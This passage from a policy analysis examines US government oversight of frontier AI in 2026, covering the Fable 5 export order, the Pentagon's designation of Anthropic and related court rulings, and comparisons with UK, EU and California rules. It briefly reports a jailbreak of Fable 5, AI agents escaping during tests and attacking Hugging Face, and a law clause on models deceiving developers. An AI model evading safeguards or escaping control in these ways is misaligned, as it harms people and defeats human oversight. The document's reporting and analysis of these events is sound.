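None of these arguments justifies hiding the legal authority. The government can keep lawyers' advice to officials private and still state which law it is relying on, as agencies routinely do when they issue rules. The only record ONCD identified on the subject is the 24 May draft, which predates the order Trump signed by nine days. Testing a model that a company has offered for testing takes very little authority, as the administration might point out. The government would need more authority to stop a company from releasing a model or choosing its own customers, so the missing legal basis matters most if the critics are right about how voluntary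 the system is.

No one has offered a reason for keeping the grounds of appeal secret, and there may not be one. A developer needs to know whether it can contest a designation, who would hear the case and how long that would take. An adversary would gain almost nothing from knowing this.

### What Congress, small companies and outside testers can't do

Protect Democracy argues that Congress can't properly oversee programmes without seeing their terms. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who has proposed her own frontier AI law, called the decision to withhold the framework "disappointing". Congressional committees have better tools than a FOIA request, since they can subpoena documents and read classified ones in private, but the majority party usually decides whether to use them. CBS News notes that Democratic lawmakers take power in January, so they may soon be able to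 demand the framework.

Secrecy creates a more immediate problem for smaller AI companies. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the August briefing may not volunteer for review because they don't know what it involves. Many may never need to, since Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. But a company whose next model might qualify has to plan its release without knowing the rules, while three of its largest competitors commented on the draft.

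A small software or security company that wants to become a trusted partner is in a similar position. While it waits for general release, a rival with early access can use the model to find and fix flaws in its own products. That would make the rival's customers safer, which is the point of the programme. But the company left out has no published criteria to meet and can't tell whether officials considered it. Protect Democracy worries that officials might favour companies that have given money to the president's causes. It offers no evidence that this has happened, and without published criteria, neither it nor an honest official can easily show whether it has.

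Outside testers can't check the government's work either. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed the setup mistake in its Zero Energy test, so readers could take it into account. A similar mistake in the classified benchmark might delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through, and only people with access to the test could find it.

Protect Democracy also argues that evaluators don't know whether the government tests for the kind of behaviour seen in the Hugging Face attack. Judging by the order, the benchmark may not cover this, because it measures whether a model can hack, which doesn't show whether the model would do so without being asked. Private testers would want to concentrate on this behaviour if the government doesn't test for it, but they may be duplicating the government's work if it does.

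Foreign governments also have to guess what the rules are. Axios couldn't establish whether any of them could qualify as trusted partners. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) raises the possibility that the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Britain's institute depends on such sharing for its tests.

### Was there much to hide?

A Semafor column offered a less sinister explanation for the secrecy: there "isn't a ball to hide yet". It argued that nobody knows how to certify that a model is safe, just as nobody could have certified the aeroplanes of the 1920s, and that private companies know more about AI safety than the government does. On this view, the framework's real use is to give officials early notice of new AI abilities, including some that might help them attack or defend computer networks.

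The details that have since come out are partly consistent with this. The framework is only seven pages long and reportedly doesn't define its main terms. A rigorous method for judging frontier models would probably need more space, although much of the detail may be in the classified benchmark.

But if the framework contains so little, it is hard to see how publishing it would do "grave damage" to national security. Perhaps the seven pages are mostly ordinary procedure with a few sensitive details, and officials found it easier to withhold the whole document than to argue over each line. This is a common failing in government offices, and a judge could quickly find out whether it happened here by reading the pages in private.

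The column's argument is also weaker now than it was in early August. By 17 September officials had sent the 28 messages about who could use covered models, and the NSA has since reportedly slowed some models down. These are decisions about particular companies, whatever the state of the science behind them.

Publishing the framework would let readers judge how much reassurance to take from a government review, though it might not make the government more popular, since they might be dismayed by how thin the framework is. At present, a hospital choosing an AI system can't tell whether a model that has been through the process passed a demanding test or was only held on a government computer for 30 days.

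## Can oversight become a way to pressure AI companies?

An official who can delay a model's release can demand something in return for allowing it. The demand may be proper, such as fixing a dangerous flaw, or improper, such as dropping a lawsuit. Sometimes the official won't need to demand anything, because a company that fears a delay has a reason to please the government on other matters.

### How a delay becomes a bargaining tool

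Suppose officials want a concession from a company that is about to release a model, and may hold the model back if the company refuses. A company that cares only about money should give way whenever the concession costs less than the chance of a hold, multiplied by its length in days and the loss per day. The numbers in this example are invented, except that the 19 days match a real case described below:

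0.3 × 19 days × $20 million a day = $114 million

The company should accept any demand that costs it less than $114 million, even though there is a 70% chance that officials would never have held the model back.

This assumes that conceding removes the risk. If a 10% chance of a hold remained after the company conceded, the concession would be worth only 0.2 × 19 × $20 million, or $76 million. A company might also refuse because conceding once invites another demand. The formula leaves out customers who switch to a rival during the hold and never come back, and counting them would make conceding worth more.

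The rules officials work under can greatly change the result. A quick appeal shortens a wrongful hold, and published criteria make such a hold less likely for a company that clearly meets them. The table uses the same hypothetical loss of $20 million a day.

| Rules | Chance of a hold | Days | Largest concession worth making |
|---|---|---|---|
| No published criteria, no appeal | 30% | 19 | $114 million |
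| An appeal decided in three days | 30% | 3 | $18 million |
| Published criteria that the company clearly meets | 2% | 19 | $7.6 million |
| Both | 2% | 3 | $1.2 million |

Officials keep a little leverage even in the last row, because they can still be slow or wrong.

Officials can also use this leverage to make a company fix a model that would help criminals break into a hospital. Presumably, most of the 80% of Americans who support a blocking power have this kind of use in mind. So when a company gives in, officials haven't necessarily abused their power. To judge whether they have, outsiders need to know what officials asked for and how good their evidence was.

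### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic had two new models. Fable 5 was on general release, and Mythos 5 was available only to a restricted group. Researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it do cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government. The NSA reviewed it, and about six senior officials joined three calls with Anthropic, according to Digital Today, a South Korean news site. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he was making the wrong decision.

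At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from using either model, wherever they were. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

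The White House presented this as a last resort. A senior official told Politico that it came "after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that Amodei had refused to cooperate and that the administration had acted reluctantly.

Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, known flaws, which the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any jailbreak. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar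 point in an open letter.

The two sides may have been applying different standards. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes between restricting a model because it gives attackers something new and restricting it because it has a dangerous ability at all. Anthropic's defence is strong under the first standard but irrelevant under the second. Hoefer gives a fair argument for the second, which is that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. But if Anthropic was right about what GPT-5.5 could do, a government that applied the second standard consistently would have had to restrict that model too, and no such order appears to have become public.

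Outsiders can't settle the matter because the Commerce Department has not published its letter. Anthropic said the letter contained no details of the security concern. One report, based on a single source, suggested that officials were also worried about a China-linked group using Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and on 1 July, nineteen days after the order, Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported. According to Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models.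 Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organisations.

Most of these conditions address officials' stated concern. The promise to coordinate on future models is more worrying, because it could give officials a say over later releases that no statute gives them. The Atlantic Council notes that the two sides negotiated the terms privately, whereas the government explains many export restrictions in the Federal Register.

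Some people suspected that the order was really about Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon, but Sacks denied it. Two days after the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted that his department had thrown Anthropic out of its building "forever" three months before and that "every passing day proves why that was the right move", according to Fortune (2026). His remarks show that the hostility remained, but his department did not issue the order. There is no public evidence that officials asked Anthropic to give way on the Pentagon's demands in return for its models, though they could have done so without anyone outside the talks knowing.

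It is also unclear whether the law allowed the order. Export controls usually apply to something that crosses a border, while Fable 5's weights stayed on American servers and foreigners only sent it prompts. The government can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", but Reddie considers it debatable whether this covers using a chatbot. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. No court appears to have ruled on the order, and Anthropic had almost no chance to seek a ruling in the ninety minutes it was given on a Friday evening.

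### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI agreed without much enthusiasm. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" and that he hoped to release GPT-5.6 more widely a couple of weeks later. Lutnick, who had signed the order against Anthropic, discussed GPT-5.6 with Altman and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

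A source familiar with the talks told Axios that officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. That is a reasonable purpose. If the model is very good at hacking, limiting it to selected users for a few weeks is also a small burden, since those users can repair their systems before the wider release.

OpenAI was not formally required to agree, but it had just seen the government take a rival's models off the market in an evening. In the formula's terms, that would have raised its estimate of the chance of a hold and made a short delay seem like a minor concession. The source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the order against Anthropic, which suggests that it might have agreed anyway. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company in this position is glad to help or afraid to refuse.

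### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The best-documented case began as a contract dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two bans.

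The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, describes a meeting on 24 February 2026 at which Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop other agencies and the Pentagon's partners from working with it. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. It's hard to believe both that a company is too dangerous to buy from and that the country can't do without it, so the two threats make more sense as pressure than as a judgement about security.

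Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the changeover. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

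Losing the Pentagon's business would not have hurt Anthropic much by itself. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The threat came from the ban on dealings with contractors, a government power that the Pentagon was using to win a dispute with its own supplier. Many of those contractors are large companies that also buy Claude for other work. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

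Anthropic didn't give way, although the sums were probably far larger than the $114 million in the example. It told the court that dropping the two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It may also have expected the courts to help. The formula works badly for a company that is very reluctant to make the concession, and such companies are the most likely to end up in court.

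### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so two courts heard the dispute. Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government on 25 September.

| | California court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 military procurement law | A 2018 law covering procurement across government |
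| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same without the speech.

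Lin found evidence of motive in the government's own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". The four-page memo that justified the designation cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo, emailed Amodei two days later about the contract and said "we are very close here", which seems inconsistent with treating the company as a saboteur. The Pentagon had also given Anthropic a top-secret clearance while the same restrictions were in force.

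Lin also ruled that the Pentagon had given Anthropic no chance to respond before it acted, and that the 2010 law was about enemies who sabotage military systems. But Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and accepted that it could choose any supplier.

However, MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the appeals court's majority, Judge Gregory Katsas joined by Judge Neomi Rao, thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic over its contract terms rather than its advocacy. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse some tasks, and this had stopped government users from doing things they wanted to do. The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". They also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision.

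The 2018 law covers anyone who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority treated Anthropic's training of Claude as manipulation because it read the law as covering what a supplier does to a product, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was worried about sabotage by foreign adversaries, and warned that contractors would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

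The rulings also seem to conflict on whether Anthropic could enforce its limits through the model, but both can be right. Lin found that the limits on military use were purely contractual and that Anthropic couldn't see, change or shut down a copy of Claude once the Pentagon had it. The appeals court relied on Anthropic's ability to train restrictions into a model. A company that can't alter a copy it has delivered can still train the next one differently. But the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and Lin noted that the government had not explained why those tests wouldn't catch such restrictions.

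Supporters of the Pentagon have a good argument about the contract. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. An army would be foolish to depend on a weapon whose maker might object to how it was used. That is a reason to buy from another supplier, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth's announcement required a company that makes aircraft parts to stop using Claude in its payroll department.

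Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling could apply to almost any government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and the court does not appear to have decided yet. In California, the government was expected to appeal (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but it can't enforce the wider boycott.

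The label still matters outside the courtroom. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael repeated on television on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk. Anthropic had already warned investors that, whatever the courts decide, the dispute could make customers delay or abandon purchases (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). But the pressure has clearly not crippled the company, which investors valued at almost $2 trillion.

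### When does persuasion become coercion?

American officials may criticise a company, argue with it and ask it for favours, but they may not use threats to punish or suppress speech they dislike, even indirectly. Most of these limits come from two Supreme Court cases.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission had no power to ban books, but in its letters it thanked the distributor in advance for cooperating and mentioned that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer also visited to check what the distributor had done. The distributor stopped selling the books. The court ruled that this was unconstitutional censorship because the distributor had good reason to treat the letters as threats.

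*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) is closer to the bargaining example. The gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had told insurers she would go easier on unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. A regulator can enforce insurance law and speak against guns, but can't offer insurers leniency in order to silence gun groups.

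Lower courts look at an official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the recipient, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the message mentioned bad consequences. No single factor is decisive.

On the known facts, the request to OpenAI looks more like persuasion than coercion. Nobody has reported a threat, and Altman's mild complaint doesn't sound like a response to one. But the officials' power over the company suggests coercion, and the recent order against Anthropic had made that power very obvious. OpenAI would also have to show that officials were trying to suppress speech and not only to delay a product, which would be difficult unless a court treated the release of a model as speech.

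The order on Fable 5 was coercive, but the legal questions are whether the government had the authority to issue it and whether it was punishing Anthropic for its views. The Pentagon dispute makes it reasonable to suspect punishment, but Amazon's report and the NSA's review give the government a much better explanation than it had in March. Challenging the order on ordinary grounds would also have been hard, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law on suing agencies.

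Hegseth's ultimatum in February had a deadline and a penalty, so it was coercive too. The two courts disagree about what he was trying to coerce. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited *Vullo* when it rejected the government's argument that a contract negotiation involves no speech. If the appeals court is right that the Pentagon acted only because of the contract term, these precedents don't help Anthropic much.

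*Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, but a great deal of improper pressure has nothing to do with speech. An official who delayed a model to get the government a lower price or a friend a job might break other laws, but probably wouldn't violate the First Amendment.

### Favouritism and capture

A government that can hold back one company's model can also help that company's rivals. On the evening the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI. In a leaked memo, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told staff that the Pentagon disliked the company partly because it had not supported President Trump. In June, the government gave Anthropic an order with ninety minutes to comply, but only made a request of OpenAI and discussed it with the company.

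The difference in June has innocent explanations. GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale, so OpenAI could delay it without cutting anyone off, and the White House said Anthropic had refused to cooperate. Officials also restricted OpenAI's model, which they might not have done if they were only trying to help the company. But as with the choice of trusted partners, officials can't easily prove they were fair without a published standard.

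Amazon's part in the affair showed that a report to the right official can get a product taken off the market within days. No evidence suggests that Amazon acted in bad faith, and a company that finds a dangerous flaw in someone else's model should report it. But less scrupulous companies will have noticed how quickly such a report can work, so officials need some way to test these reports and hear the other side before they act.

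The opposite worry is that companies will control the officials who oversee them, which economists call regulatory capture. An agency may come to depend on a few large companies for information, expertise and future jobs, and then write rules that suit them. Even strict rules can suit a large company if its smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. A start-up about to run out of money might not survive a 19-day hold that a large company would barely notice.

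Sacks has accused Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers of AI to get rules that favour it. Anthropic does want a law that would let the government block unsafe models. However, it has suffered more from government action this year than any other American AI developer, so any attempt to capture its overseers has largely failed. A better reason for concern is that the largest companies got to comment on the unpublished federal framework for testing models, while smaller ones did not.

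A more direct example is Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel that Hegseth set up in September to advise on military technology. Its leaders include Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril. They work under Emil Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic. In November a federal judge described the panel's activities as "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records, according to International Business Times UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The non-profit running the project says taking part gives no advantage in winning contracts. The panel didn't exist when the Pentagon designated Anthropic, so it can't have influenced that decision, but it could influence later ones.

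The same agency can both pressure AI companies and be captured by them. Officials may bully a company they dislike and defer to one they like, and private negotiations make both easier.

### Is the fault in oversight itself?

Government testing played a clear part in only one of the three cases. Officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 because they had previewed it and knew roughly what it could do. A report from Amazon led to the order on Fable 5, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about a contract. Officials used export-control and procurement laws that Congress passed before CAISI or the executive order on frontier models existed, so abolishing government testing would have left those powers in place.

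Testing could still make the pressure worse. Officials who see a model early can ask for changes before the public knows it exists, and the company can agree without anyone noticing. The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if that information can lead to a ban.

The lack of published criteria explains much of what went wrong in June. Anthropic couldn't know in advance which abilities would get a model restricted, how serious a jailbreak had to be, how much notice it would get or how to appeal. With published criteria, Anthropic could have argued about the evidence and the public could have judged the result, though Fable 5 might still have been restricted, because the government might have had a good case. Hoefer points out that the government already had a unit able to test the models and lacked only a standard linking the unit's findings to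 restrictions.

The Pentagon case shows that published rules can leave officials nearly as much freedom as secret ones when the wording is vague. The laws on supply chain risk were public and required written findings and notice to Congress, and Anthropic was able to go to court. Hegseth still used them against an American company over a contract term, and two judges found that the word "manipulate" was broad enough to allow it.

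The appeals were also slow. Anthropic sued on 9 March and waited 171 days for Lin's ruling and 200 for the other ruling. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in the meantime because it saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures after 17 days, which is fast for a court, but an equally quick order would have shortened the Fable 5 shutdown by only two days. In the formula, an appeal reduces a company's expected loss only if it is decided well before the hold ends.

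Even the best rules would leave some risk of pressure. To stop a dangerous model quickly, a government must sometimes act before it has complete evidence, and officials will always have some discretion over when to do so. But if the criteria were clear and appeals were decided within days, companies would have much less reason to seek officials' goodwill.

Three cases from one administration, two of them involving the same company, are limited evidence. They are also probably unrepresentative, because they became public when officials acted openly or someone talked to a reporter. They would not include a case in which a company quietly dropped a lawsuit or softened a critical report to get its model released on time.

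## How do Britain, the EU, California and China treat what AI companies tell them?

The American disputes of 2026 mostly involved rules that officials had not published or had not written with AI in mind. Other governments have written down more of what an AI company must tell them and what officials may do with the information. Britain relies on companies giving access voluntarily, the European Union and California have statutes, and China approves chatbots before the public can use them.

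| | Britain | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What officials may demand | Nothing by law | Documents, answers and access to models | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | A safety file and explanations of training data |
| Who holds it | AI Security Institute, inside the science ministry | AI Office, inside the European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | Cyberspace Administration and its provincial offices |
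| What must stay confidential | Information that companies gave in confidence | Trade secrets, security matters, investigations | Reports are exempt from public-records requests | State secrets, trade secrets, personal information |
| What the public sees | Test results that the institute chooses to publish | Some decisions, none so far | Companies' own safety reports, and anonymised summaries from 2027 | Names of approved services |
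| Who can challenge a decision | Anyone refused a record | Mainly the companies, in the EU's courts | Companies, if the attorney general sues them | Companies, in principle |

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and answers to its minister. Parliament has never passed a law setting out the institute's powers or duties, so the government did not need a vote when, in February 2025, it renamed the body from the AI Safety Institute and shifted its focus from subjects such as bias towards crime and national security.

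The institute tests models by agreement with their developers, who can stop taking part. The ministry also wants other things from developers. Its legally non-binding memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, signed in July 2025, covers data centres and the use of AI in public services as well as sharing technical information with the institute. A minister hoping for a new data centre may not welcome a harsh test report, though there is no public evidence that a minister has interfered with one.

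No special law protects what the institute learns. A company has to rely on its agreement with the institute, the ordinary law of confidence and the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Anyone can ask the ministry for the institute's records. Four exemptions seem most likely to apply:

- Section 41 covers information that somebody gave the ministry in confidence, if they could sue over its release.
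- Section 43 covers trade secrets and information whose release would harm somebody's commercial interests.
- Section 24 covers information that officials need to withhold for national security.
- Section 23 covers information that came from the intelligence agencies or relates to them.

Under sections 43 and 24, officials must still release the information unless the public interest in secrecy is stronger. Sections 41 and 23 don't require that separate test. Section 41 covers information received from others, so it would fit a document from OpenAI better than a result the institute produced itself. The public therefore has a stronger claim to the institute's own findings than to the company documents behind them.

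Someone whose request fails can complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator who can read the withheld records and order their release. Either side can then appeal to a tribunal. This process is much easier than going straight to court, as Protect Democracy did in Washington. A company that disagrees with a test result has no special route of appeal, but it can refuse to cooperate with the next test.

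British law does less to keep companies' information from other parts of the government. Section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets anyone pass information to the intelligence services to help with their work, even if that breaks a duty of confidence. An official could therefore lawfully give an AI company's list of software flaws to GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. In 2018, GCHQ publicly described its own procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw. No case of the institute passing on such a list appears to have become public.

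The institute has no duty to publish either. It announced in 2024 that it would keep the details of its methods confidential and publish selected results, but it can be quick and blunt. In July 2026, it and CAISI published an assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, a week after the model's release, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. The testers reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. On a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

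Kimi K3 had already been released, so the testers probably had few of Moonshot's secrets to protect. It would be more informative to know what the institute does when a developer shows it an unreleased model and asks it to stay quiet about a bad result. The public record doesn't show how often this happens.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers companies that put a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever they are based. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Amendments made a few days before that date postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Companies have until August 2027 to make general-purpose models released before August 2025 comply.

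Under Article 91 of the amended EU AI Act, the Commission may ask a developer for the documents the Act requires it to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to judge whether the developer is complying (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission must explain the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. The article has no exception for trade secrets.

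Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the documents aren't enough, or if it is investigating a large-scale risk. It can ask for access through an API, the connection that other companies' software uses to reach the model, or through other technical means, "including source code". The article doesn't mention the model's weights, and it is unclear whether the Office could ask for a copy of them. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Under Article 93, it can then ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses a request under any of these articles risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

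Article 78 allows officials to request only data that is strictly necessary, and requires them to protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it. The duty of confidentiality also covers anyone else involved in applying the Act, which would include the outside experts. The Commission can share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it.

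Oxford Law Blogs (2025) published a criticism that Article 78 is structurally unbalanced and obstructs regulatory scrutiny. The criticism seems stronger for scrutiny by outsiders than by the AI Office. Article 78 lists inspections and investigations among the interests that confidentiality should protect, so a developer would struggle to use it to justify refusing officials. Researchers and journalists can request the Commission's documents under the EU's general access rules, but those rules also protect commercial interests and investigations.

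The 2026 amendments added a stricter rule in Article 75a, which lets officials use the information they collect only for the purposes of the Act. Officials must also publish their decisions on fines and name the companies. These rules cover the AI Office's supervision of AI systems, such as a chatbot made by the company that built its underlying model, but the articles on models don't include either rule. A court might still limit how officials use an answer about a model, since they must state a purpose when they ask for it. It would have been simpler to write the same limit into both parts of the law.

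### Four months of enforcement in Brussels

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. The requests were headed "Simple request for information". This is confusing because the new rules on AI systems use "simple request" for one that a company may decline, while these requests fall under Article 91, which requires an answer.

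The requests covered security, outside testing, monitoring and copyright. The Commission confirmed that more than 30 companies had received one but did not name them (Boursorama, *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, 2026).

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were a harder test for the EU. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Both companies later gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

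On 6 November the Office asked the companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). This limits what the Commission can learn by questioning them.

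The companies also have a possible legal defence. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but lawmakers presumably meant planned trials, not accidental break-ins. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports another argument, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. If the research exemption applies, the AI Office would have little authority over the kind of incident that worried it most this year.

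Bloomberg also reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources asked for anonymity because the information was confidential, so somebody had leaked the regulator's plans. The report doesn't reveal any of the companies' technical secrets, and the sources may not have been officials.

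A company can defend itself better under these rules than Anthropic could in June. The Commission normally has to give the company at least ten working days to respond before restricting its model, but can act faster in an emergency. The Commission must also show the company its preliminary findings before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

In the EU, employees and contractors of a model developer can report problems through an anonymous inbox and answer officials' follow-up questions there without giving their names. Businesses that build products on somebody else's model have a separate channel. Other people have fewer options, because the public complaints tool requires them to identify themselves and doesn't accept complaints about the duties of model developers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the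 EU* (2026).

The AI Office does not appear to have fined a model developer or carried out an Article 92 evaluation. About 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It is also under pressure from Washington. After the EU fined Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The first three to six months are not yet over, and Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that they would probably set the tone for years.

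### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report certain things to the state, but the law gives officials no power to demand a model or inspect a company's offices. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

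A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is surprisingly narrow:

1. theft of a model's weights, or other unauthorised access to them, that results in death or injury;
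2. harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage;
3. loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
4. a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

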